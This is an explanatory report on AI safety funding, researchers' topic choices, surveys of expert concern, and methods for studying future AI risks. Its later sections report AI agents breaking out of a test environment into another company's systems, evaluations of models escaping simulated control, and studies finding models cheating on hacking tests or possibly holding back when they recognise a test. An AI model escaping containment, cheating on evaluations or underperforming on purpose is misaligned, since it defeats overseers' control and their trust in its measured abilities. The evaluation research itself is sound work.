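The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals include some double counting, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller grantmakers in the table, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

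The 2026 total is also mostly a forecast. By mid-October, Coefficient's two relevant funds had published $287 million in grants for the year. Manifund found three more grants missing from the public database, worth a total of at least $240 million, although one of them covers two years. Together these grants come to about $527 million, a little over half of the expected billion, some of which is for risks other than AI. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations brings the total to about $590 million. That is more than all the funders in the table combined gave in 2025, so spending has clearly grown, though it may not have tripled.

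The 2025 figures are more reliable but still rough. Coefficient's $409 million combines $324 million from a fund for advanced AI with $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient separately said it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

Much of this money doesn't pay for research. Coefficient supports training, events, media and shared offices. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, for years the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only donor, wants to fund efforts to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches. Some of the money isn't for future risks, either. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million in the table comes from its AI resilience programme, which includes cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

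About 245 of McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents are at AI companies or three government bodies, which aren't funded by donations. Dividing $566 million among the other 855 gives about $660,000 each, far more than a typical nonprofit spends on an employee. Part of the gap comes from multi-year grants, such as the $25.6 million that Coefficient awarded BlueDot in 2025 for three years, and part from computing costs and the non-research spending. But the gap also suggests that the head count is too low, and that much of the money reaches people at universities and small projects that McAleese didn't list.

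Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of this funding who studies technology culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported that she attributes more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Her total covers money already given over many years, so it isn't comparable to the $1 billion that Coefficient has allocated for 2026 alone.

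Weiss-Blatt's map supports the claim that a few people pay for most of this work. Coefficient alone accounted for 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's figures. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured, but her map can't show what the public would think of AI without those donations.

Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, gives a larger historical total. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion, though newly found records may account for part of the rise. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the labels for what each grant was for, and that some totals are guesses about funders that publish nothing. By comparison, the funders in the bulletin expect to give more than half as much in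 2026 alone as Trace has recorded over about two decades.

### Money for present harms

The nearest counterpart among foundations is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, Mellon, MacArthur and Mozilla. The members have committed $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. They will make grants in five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The security area includes holding companies to account for driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

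Much of that is about present harms, such as the use of artists' work without permission. Other parts are more about the future, such as the fear that AI will replace workers, which concerns the next decade at least as much as this one. The coalition also mostly isn't offering to pay for research. Humanity AI (2026) announced a $10 million open call in September for community-led projects in which workers, artists, students and teachers would help decide how AI is built and used.

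The money for the open call comes from a small shared fund. Cummings (2026) reported in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million* that the coalition had given about $8 million to its first 12 grantees in May and kept back the other $10 million. The members are supposed to give out most of the $500 million through their own programmes, where it will be hard to distinguish from grants they would have made anyway.

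Some AI philanthropy is not clearly aimed at either present harms or future risks. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, after a first fund of the same size in 2025. The recipients are local arts organisations, newsrooms and groups that help people find housing or claim benefits, and they will use the money to explore how AI could help their work. Anyone who adds up "AI and society" grants will include this money by mistake unless they read the grant descriptions.

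Foundation funding for future risks in 2025 was between five and six times Humanity AI's funding for present harms. But Humanity AI is only one coalition, and its members and many other foundations also pay for civil rights, privacy and consumer protection work that increasingly involves AI. More importantly, foundations probably pay for only a small part of the work on present harms.

Many of the people who study algorithmic bias earn ordinary academic salaries from universities. Companies pay for other work on present harms, such as testing products for unfair results, protecting personal data, removing abusive images and catching fraudsters. A bank that checks its lending model for discrimination will probably record the cost under compliance, so nobody outside the bank will see it listed as spending on AI ethics.

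If each such person costs an employer $200,000 a year, including overheads, then just 2,830 of them across the world's universities, regulators and companies would cost as much as all the giving in Manifund's 2025 figures. About 9,300 would match the expected total for 2026. The privacy, fraud and abuse teams of the largest technology companies may well have more than 2,830 people by themselves, and perhaps more than 9,300.

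Most of those employees aren't researchers, however. A moderator who reviews reported images all day reduces a present harm without discovering anything new about it, and much of the abuse that moderators deal with is unrelated to AI. Present harms probably receive more money than future risks if the routine work of preventing damage is counted, but the answer is much less certain for research alone.

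The philanthropic figures also exclude the companies' spending on future risks. McAleese counts only 90 technical full-time equivalents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined, but they are well paid and use a lot of expensive computing. He included only teams he could identify from what the companies publish, so the true number could be considerably higher.

### Government money

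Public bodies set up specifically for AI tend to focus on the most capable systems. McAleese counts 135 full-time equivalents at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together, about an eighth of his total. All three bodies date from 2023 or later.

These institutes also help pay for research elsewhere. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a shared fund of more than £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences among its other backers, so not all of the money is public. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation work with the American centre on AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its awards are about $1.5 million each and last one year.

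Some of this work also helps with systems already in use, as do some conference papers on the same subjects. But control and alignment are prominent in both programmes, and neither is mainly about discrimination or privacy.

Governments deal with present AI harms mostly through agencies that existed before concerns about chatbots. For example, data protection authorities investigate unlawful face-recognition systems, and employment regulators take up complaints about hiring tools. The same staff also handle cases that don't involve AI. To work out what a government spends on present AI harms, someone would have to estimate the share of each agency's caseload, and of general research grants, that involves AI. The budget of an institute with "AI" in its name is easy to find and quote, which makes public spending look more tilted towards advanced systems than it probably is.

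### Why the money and the papers lean differently

Papers on future risks are a minority of published AI safety and ethics research, but future risks receive clearly more than present harms from philanthropy labeled as AI funding. Both findings can be true because papers and grants cover different parts of the work.

Academics can write a paper on fairness without a special grant, since their university already pays them and the experiments may need only public data and a few hundred dollars of computing. People who work on existential risk more often belong to independent nonprofits, which need donors to fund every salary. These donations appear in a public database, but professors' salaries don't. Donors also fund some work that never becomes a conference paper, such as advocacy, training courses and tests for AI companies.

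Philanthropists also look for work that others aren't funding. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that building safeguards for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy", because governments won't move as fast and companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. If other donors think the same way, charitable spending on future risks is high partly because the usual sources of research money have spent so little on them.

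Future-risk funding is so concentrated that when Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation changes its mind about a topic, the decision affects a large part of the field within a year or two. Nobody has that much influence over research on present harms, because thousands of departments, agencies and firms each decide on a small part of it. A funder who wanted to shift the balance quickly would find it much easier to change the future-risk side.

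### Growing dependence on AI company wealth

Much more money may be coming. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The Next Web points out that his figure closely follows an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion.

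Berger's projection depended on both companies going public, which Anthropic did on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the article's $1.5 trillion valuation, the company's pledge alone would be worth about $75 billion.

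The $40 billion covers all causes, and most of it will probably go to areas like medicine and poverty relief. But if just 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's bulletin combined expect to give in 2026.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimated how much money would reach AI safety in a strict sense. He started with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then estimated when the owners could sell their shares, what fraction they would give away each year and how much of that would go to safety. In the main scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field could use only $0.92 billion well in the first year, because it would lack the people and organisations to spend more. About $20 billion in unused funding would build up by 2032, and the field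 could not absorb a full year's money until 2033.

Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point already looks too low. He assumes $0.22 billion for 2025, against Manifund's $566 million, and his figure for 2027 is below what Coefficient had visibly awarded by the autumn of 2026. A stricter definition of safety explains some of the difference. The $6.84 billion is 31 times his own baseline, but less than four times the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. His limit of $0.92 billion for useful spending also implies that about half of the money planned for 2026 would be wasted, unless much of it falls outside his definition. The warning about a shortage of people is still plausible, since donors can double a budget quickly but experienced researchers take years to train.

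Some people worry more about dependence on AI companies' shares than about the speed of growth. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control them. Coefficient had granted Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook's success, but the expected new funding would come from the companies that such groups investigate. The Next Web argues that a fall in those companies' value would then shrink the budget for checking them just as it made checking more necessary.

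In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude's answer was 10%, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that existing donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. If so, their money offers less protection against such a loss than it seems to.

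The second half is weaker. A crash might mean that AI had turned out less capable than investors hoped, and one of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding would be worth much less in that case. But a crash could also follow a political decision or a price war while the technology kept improving, and companies short of money might then cut their own safety teams first. Safety organisations would then need savings, but they may have little saved after the field tripled its spending plans.

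Some funders have tried to protect their independence. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient and its main donors invest in AI and biosecurity companies, but by default they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in the firms their policy grants might affect. Neither rule would replace the money lost if AI shares fell. Research on present harms is probably less exposed to such a fall, because university salaries and regulators' budgets don't depend directly on Anthropic's value. A crash could therefore shift effort back towards present harms.

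## Why do most researchers work on present problems?

There are five common explanations. Present problems give researchers better feedback, reviewers reward measurable results on existing models, courts and customers ask about harms that have occurred, many researchers doubt the extreme outcomes, and some think that people who are suffering now should come first. Most published work studies the kinds of AI system that already exist, but much less of it studies the people those systems hurt. A good explanation of why researchers study existing systems may be a poor explanation of why they study the people harmed, and vice versa. Much of the evidence is indirect, because surveys usually cover researchers' opinions about AI and rarely their reasons for choosing a topic.

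### Feedback

A system in use gives researchers data, people who can describe what went wrong, and a way to check whether a fix worked. If a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, a researcher can collect the conversations, count the errors, change the system and count again. Researchers can't do that with a system that doesn't exist yet, and it is hard to forecast what a new technology will do.

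The same tendency affects which present harms researchers study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) contrasts explicit and implicit bias in language models. Developers can usually spot explicit bias, such as a hostile remark about a demographic group, and train a model not to express it. Implicit bias is harder to study, so people who insist on strong evidence before they act tend to neglect it.

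Data from deployed systems is probably not the main reason most researchers work on present problems, because too few papers use it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, whereas Roytburg and Miller found the two fields nearly tied. Only about 1% of the safety papers involve research on people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% use evidence from audits. Ethics papers use these kinds of evidence far more often.

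Feedback from real use therefore helps to explain the focus on present problems in AI ethics better than in AI safety. Most safety researchers get their feedback from benchmarks, which are standard tests that score a model. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but their scores can be misleading. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a review by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general ability.

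### Careers

Doctoral students need accepted papers within a few years, and reviewers have little time for each paper. A method that beats the previous best score is fairly quick to judge. An argument about a system that nobody has built takes longer, and reviewers may reasonably disagree about it.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people do several tasks and only some are measurable, rewards for the measurable ones draw effort away from the rest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies their theory to science. It cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

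Machine-learning researchers are particularly inclined to reward high scores. According to *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results, people in the field often consider good performance enough to justify publishing a result. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports an analysis in which 87% of machine-learning papers valued performance, a larger share than valued any other quality. It also describes a feedback loop in which an emphasis on performance leads later researchers to focus on it too.

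*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) found a roughly similar pattern in a larger and more recent dataset. The study searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for language that expressed ten values. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. The values that researchers emphasise in abstracts may differ from those that reviewers reward. "Novelty" in an abstract also often means a new method for a familiar task, which reviewers may accept much more readily than a new kind of question.

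None of these studies compares reviews of papers on present harms with reviews of papers on future risks. Career incentives probably affect researchers' choice of method more than their choice of topic, because a researcher who cares about future risks can still please reviewers by running experiments on an existing model. The findings in *Whose Safety?* are consistent with this. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of its safety papers, while the catastrophic risks that feature in the public case for AI safety are almost absent.

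### Demand from courts, regulators and customers

People who have suffered a harm can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, and someone then has to find out what happened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes a large example. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more American states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

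The dispute raises several research questions: how often the chatbot responds badly to a user in crisis, whether it does so more often with teenagers or in long conversations, and whether the age protections work. Lawyers, regulators and parents want answers, and so does OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

But demand for answers doesn't guarantee published research. Strauss and colleagues found that research on chatbot addiction lagged behind the first lawsuits over it. Some of the delay is normal, since a study takes a year or two. A company also has reason to keep its findings private if a plaintiff could use them in court. Demand may therefore lead companies to do a lot of research that never appears in counts of papers.

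Some official demand favors work on future risks, since the new government AI institutes ask mainly about the most capable systems. Legal and commercial pressure probably explains company testing and compliance work better than it explains what professors choose to study.

### Belief

A researcher who thinks that extinction or loss of control is very unlikely has little reason to work on it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, is the largest recent survey on the question. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited.

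One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted each of the 3,718 answers by hand into up to three categories. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk.

The 3% figure is easy to misread because it covers only existential risk. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The four categories together come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The malicious-use category could also include future risks, since it would cover fears of AI-designed pathogens as well as voice-cloning scams. Karanam, the main coder, concedes in a separate article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story"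 and says that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case.

Asking people for their greatest worry is also different from asking what they think is worth researching. The question allowed one worry, so anyone with several had to choose. Only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% named privacy, but surely many of the other AI researchers see a point in studying at least one of them. The value of research depends partly on whether it can help and how many people are already doing it. Someone could worry most about unemployment and still think governments, not computer scientists, should deal with it.

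Beliefs about the future seem to affect what people worry about. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Of those who thought so, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The sceptics were five times as likely to worry most about hype.

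Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Evidently, many respondents think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but are not very concerned themselves.

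Field also tested whether people knew the arguments. One term he tested was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. A system told to run a factory and one told to cure a disease would both do better if nobody switched them off, so both might come to resist it. In Field's detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. He overstates this unfamiliarity in his summary, where he writes that only 21% had heard of the term.

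The respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence were also the least worried. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, which is plausible but hard to establish from this survey. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, and it could arise partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Ten respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest. In such a small sample, they could account for a good part of the pattern. Field also had respondents read a short article, in most cases one about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.

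Both surveys predate the AI capabilities of 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues finished collecting answers in July 2024, and Field's paper is dated January 2025. Some people who thought AGI was too far away to worry about may have since changed their minds.

### The dispute over survey questions

An older survey seems to show much more concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

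Several researchers criticised the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the organisers had recruited from six leading AI venues but not from FAccT or AIES. O’Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are.

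Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, replied to such criticisms in the group's *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. She also criticised the London survey. By her count, it had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers, its organisers reported no effort to measure who had not replied, and they excluded about a fifth of the completed responses.

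Grace's defence of her sample is convincing, and the sample is probably the more representative of the two, but her defence doesn't fully answer the complaint about wording. She concedes that it isn't clear which disasters respondents had in mind, because the questions combined extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment. She also mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this would happen widely, but the median of 5% is best read only as "not negligible".

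An open question has problems too, because it favours whatever comes to mind first. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still name misinformation as the greatest worry. In Grace's own survey, which asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario.

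Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about a problem Stuart Russell had raised, that a very capable system might follow a request literally when the person meant something else. A majority (54%) called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. This suggests that many researchers who stay away from future risks accept the danger is real but doubt they could do much about it yet.

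In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey's definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so the 70% may include people who wanted more work on discrimination as well as people who feared extinction.

### Moral judgement

Some researchers think that people whom AI is hurting now have a stronger claim on their help. One reason is that these people can be identified. A researcher can ask a rejected job applicant what happened and later find out whether things improved. Another reason is that they tend to have little power. Someone rejected by an algorithm often can't inspect it or afford a lawyer, and has little influence over the company that built it. On this view, researchers who have benefited from the AI industry owe something to the people harmed by its mistakes.

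Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offer some support for the point about power. They questioned 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The panel judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

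Moral priorities can also determine methods. *Whose Safety?* is about harm to Black communities, and most of the research it covers on that harm looks at people and the institutions that use AI. A researcher who puts such harm first therefore has good reason to spend less time on benchmarks.

There is less evidence that moral judgement determines what large numbers of researchers work on. Much of it consists of public statements, such as the replies to the 2023 pause letter and van Erven's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from "much more urgent issues that are happening right now". There is also a hint of such an influence in the London survey, where 8% of women but only 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers from marginalised groups to set different priorities. But the question was about worry, and people may worry about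 bias without studying it.

The main objection is that future victims will be people too. Their suffering matters just as much even though nobody can name them yet, and many of them will probably also be poor or powerless. A defender of present work can accept this and still say that help for a known person is more certain to reach someone, and that repairing a wrong is a different duty from preventing a misfortune. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much weight the duty to prevent should have when the possible misfortune is very large.

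### What draws others to future risks

Forecasts of rapid progress make future risks seem closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions.

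The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Someone who starts a doctorate now would be in mid-career by then. Progress has also been quick compared with the panel's forecasts. In April, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, and stronger models have come out since.

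The scale of the possible loss also attracts people to research on future risks. Roytburg and Miller trace this argument to Bostrom, who held that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so research on aligning it has to come first. The argument appeals even to people who think disaster is unlikely, because a small chance of killing everyone is still a large expected loss. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance means about 30 million expected deaths. Research that cut that risk by one hundredth would save about 300,000 lives in expectation.

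The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that research can cut the risk by one hundredth, or by any known amount. The probability is also a guess, and the same arithmetic can make almost any imagined catastrophe look urgent. Still, many people outside the field accept that the stakes matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in July 2023. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

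Some specialists expect disasters well before extinction becomes possible. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) had the highest figures among the most severe risks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. Saeri and colleagues warn that the panellists rated only risks in their own areas, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than most. The panel had no dominant worry, and only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, as a top-three concern.

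Money also draws people into work on future risks. Donors who look for neglected problems have created jobs in this field that universities probably would not have. Grace writes that she has little reason to please her funders because it "has been easy to find funding for this kind of work". Few sociologists who study welfare algorithms have found funding so easily.

### Reasons that justify a choice

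Some of these explanations give researchers good reasons for their choices, but career rewards and funding mostly explain choices without justifying them. A topic doesn't become more useful because reviewers like it, and an existential risk doesn't become more likely because a donor pays people to study it. These incentives can still reflect good judgement, for example when reviewers demand measurements to keep out loose speculation, or when donors have correctly identified a gap in research.

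Feedback is a good reason to work on present problems when it lets researchers learn more or help more people, but they shouldn't pick a harm only because it is easy to count. Lawsuits also provide information about who has suffered, but people who can't afford a lawyer, or whom AI hasn't harmed yet, have less influence on the questions courts ask.

A researcher's beliefs about AI risk justify their choice of problem only as far as those beliefs are well founded. A researcher who dismisses loss of control without knowing the argument for it has a poor reason for their choice, and so does one who accepts a 5% chance of extinction without any idea of how it would happen. The duty to people suffering now and the size of a possible future loss are both direct moral reasons for choosing a problem, and opinion surveys can't show which is stronger.

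Most people probably have mixed motives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes, for instance, that the values of staff and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their commercial incentives would suggest. Researchers seem to suspect that merit alone doesn't guide their field, since a majority in the London survey thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities.

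Some researchers will move to work on future risks if a conference rewrites its reviewing guidelines or a donor pays for new research positions. Neither step is likely to persuade those who think that talk of extinction is fantasy or that the people being hurt today should come first.

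## Can risks be studied before they arrive?

Some researchers don't work on future risks because they doubt anyone can study them usefully yet. The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee what it will do to society. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

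AI only partly fits the pattern. A company can retrain a model within months, and it can test a finished model before anyone depends on it. But banks and schools will resist losing a chatbot once they have built their work around it. And once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them.

Collingridge's own answer was to develop technologies by trial and error, in small steps, with flexible designs and many separate decision-makers, so that people would learn quickly from mistakes while the damage was still small. That is good advice for a chatbot that gives wrong information about refunds, but it is much less help with a permanent loss of human control, because people could not correct the mistake and try again.

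Sceptics add that research on imagined systems may not apply to the systems companies end up building. In Scientific American, Tim van Erven complained that the scenarios in the 2023 survey of AI researchers didn't make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when it would exist. The objection has some force, because much of the early theory in AI safety concerned an ideal agent that pursues a fixed, explicit goal. Later chatbots learned from huge amounts of human writing and had no such goal written into them, and some of the mathematics about ideal agents has so far found little use.

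Early research on AI risks is more likely to remain useful if it assumes little about how future systems will be built. A proof about one kind of agent is of little use if nobody builds that kind. A more general observation, such as that a system trained to get a high score may find a way to get it without doing the work, applies to many designs.

### Forecasts and scenarios

To make a forecast, an organiser writes a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, asks experts or members of the public for probabilities, and combines them, usually by taking the median. After the deadline, the organiser can score each forecaster. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who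 gave it 20% scores 0.64.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for questions that resolve soon and often, such as how a model will do on a benchmark next year, but it can't do much for forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as high. If humanity survives, the forecasts will score 0.000014 and 0.0009, both almost perfect, and if it doesn't, they can't be scored at all. People therefore have to judge such forecasts by the reasoning behind them, which surveys rarely collect. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and called for funding to assess each risk properly. Little of that work reaches the main machine-learning conferences, which have accepted only eight papers on strategy and forecasting since 2019.

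A scenario exercise can be run without estimating how likely the scenario is. The organisers choose a starting point, such as a company discovering that someone has stolen its best model, and either write out what follows or assign roles and announce new events during play. The useful product is a list of decisions that nobody had prepared for, such as who is allowed to shut the system down or which official the company should call at night.

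A detailed scenario can be misleading because it feels more likely than it is. If it needs five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 17% chance. Participants may also spend the next year preparing for that particular scenario. Turning parts of a scenario into tests can reduce the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, examines the fear that an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's control by putting current models in simulated escape situations to see how they fail.

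### Threat models and tests for dangerous abilities

Threat modelling means tracing the steps by which a harm could occur. An analyst starts from the damage, such as a company losing control of its network, and works backwards, asking who would do it, what they would need, what they would have to do first, and where someone could stop them. This shows which steps of the attack are hardest and where a defence would help most.

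The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this approach for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which it divided into 32 steps. Counting steps shows a model's progress before it can complete the whole attack, which a pass-or-fail test would miss. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 without ever finishing.

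A threat model fails when an attacker takes a route it doesn't include, as happened in AISI's next major test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated network called Zero Energy, which had been through threat modelling and a security design review. Its builders meant to leave no way in, but two OpenAI models found one.

Both networks are used to test for dangerous abilities. In this kind of test, the tester picks a task that stands in for the dangerous one, gives the model suitable tools, usually switches off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and repeats the task several times. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years, in chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. These tests measure what a model can do, but don't show whether anyone will use it that way.

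A test can underestimate a model's abilities if the tester used poor tools or the model recognised the test and held back, and it can overestimate them if the model cheated. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Without the cheating, the pass rate was 26.1%. Listing the forbidden behaviour and warning that cheating meant failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under these stricter instructions.

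Kouremetis notes that earlier audits found far less cheating, with NIST, the American standards agency, detecting it in only 0.3% of the records from a hacking benchmark. Differences in the models and detection methods may partly explain the gap. AISI describes its own figures as lower bounds because it uses a language model to look for cheating. It counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope, and by that standard all five models it examined had cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

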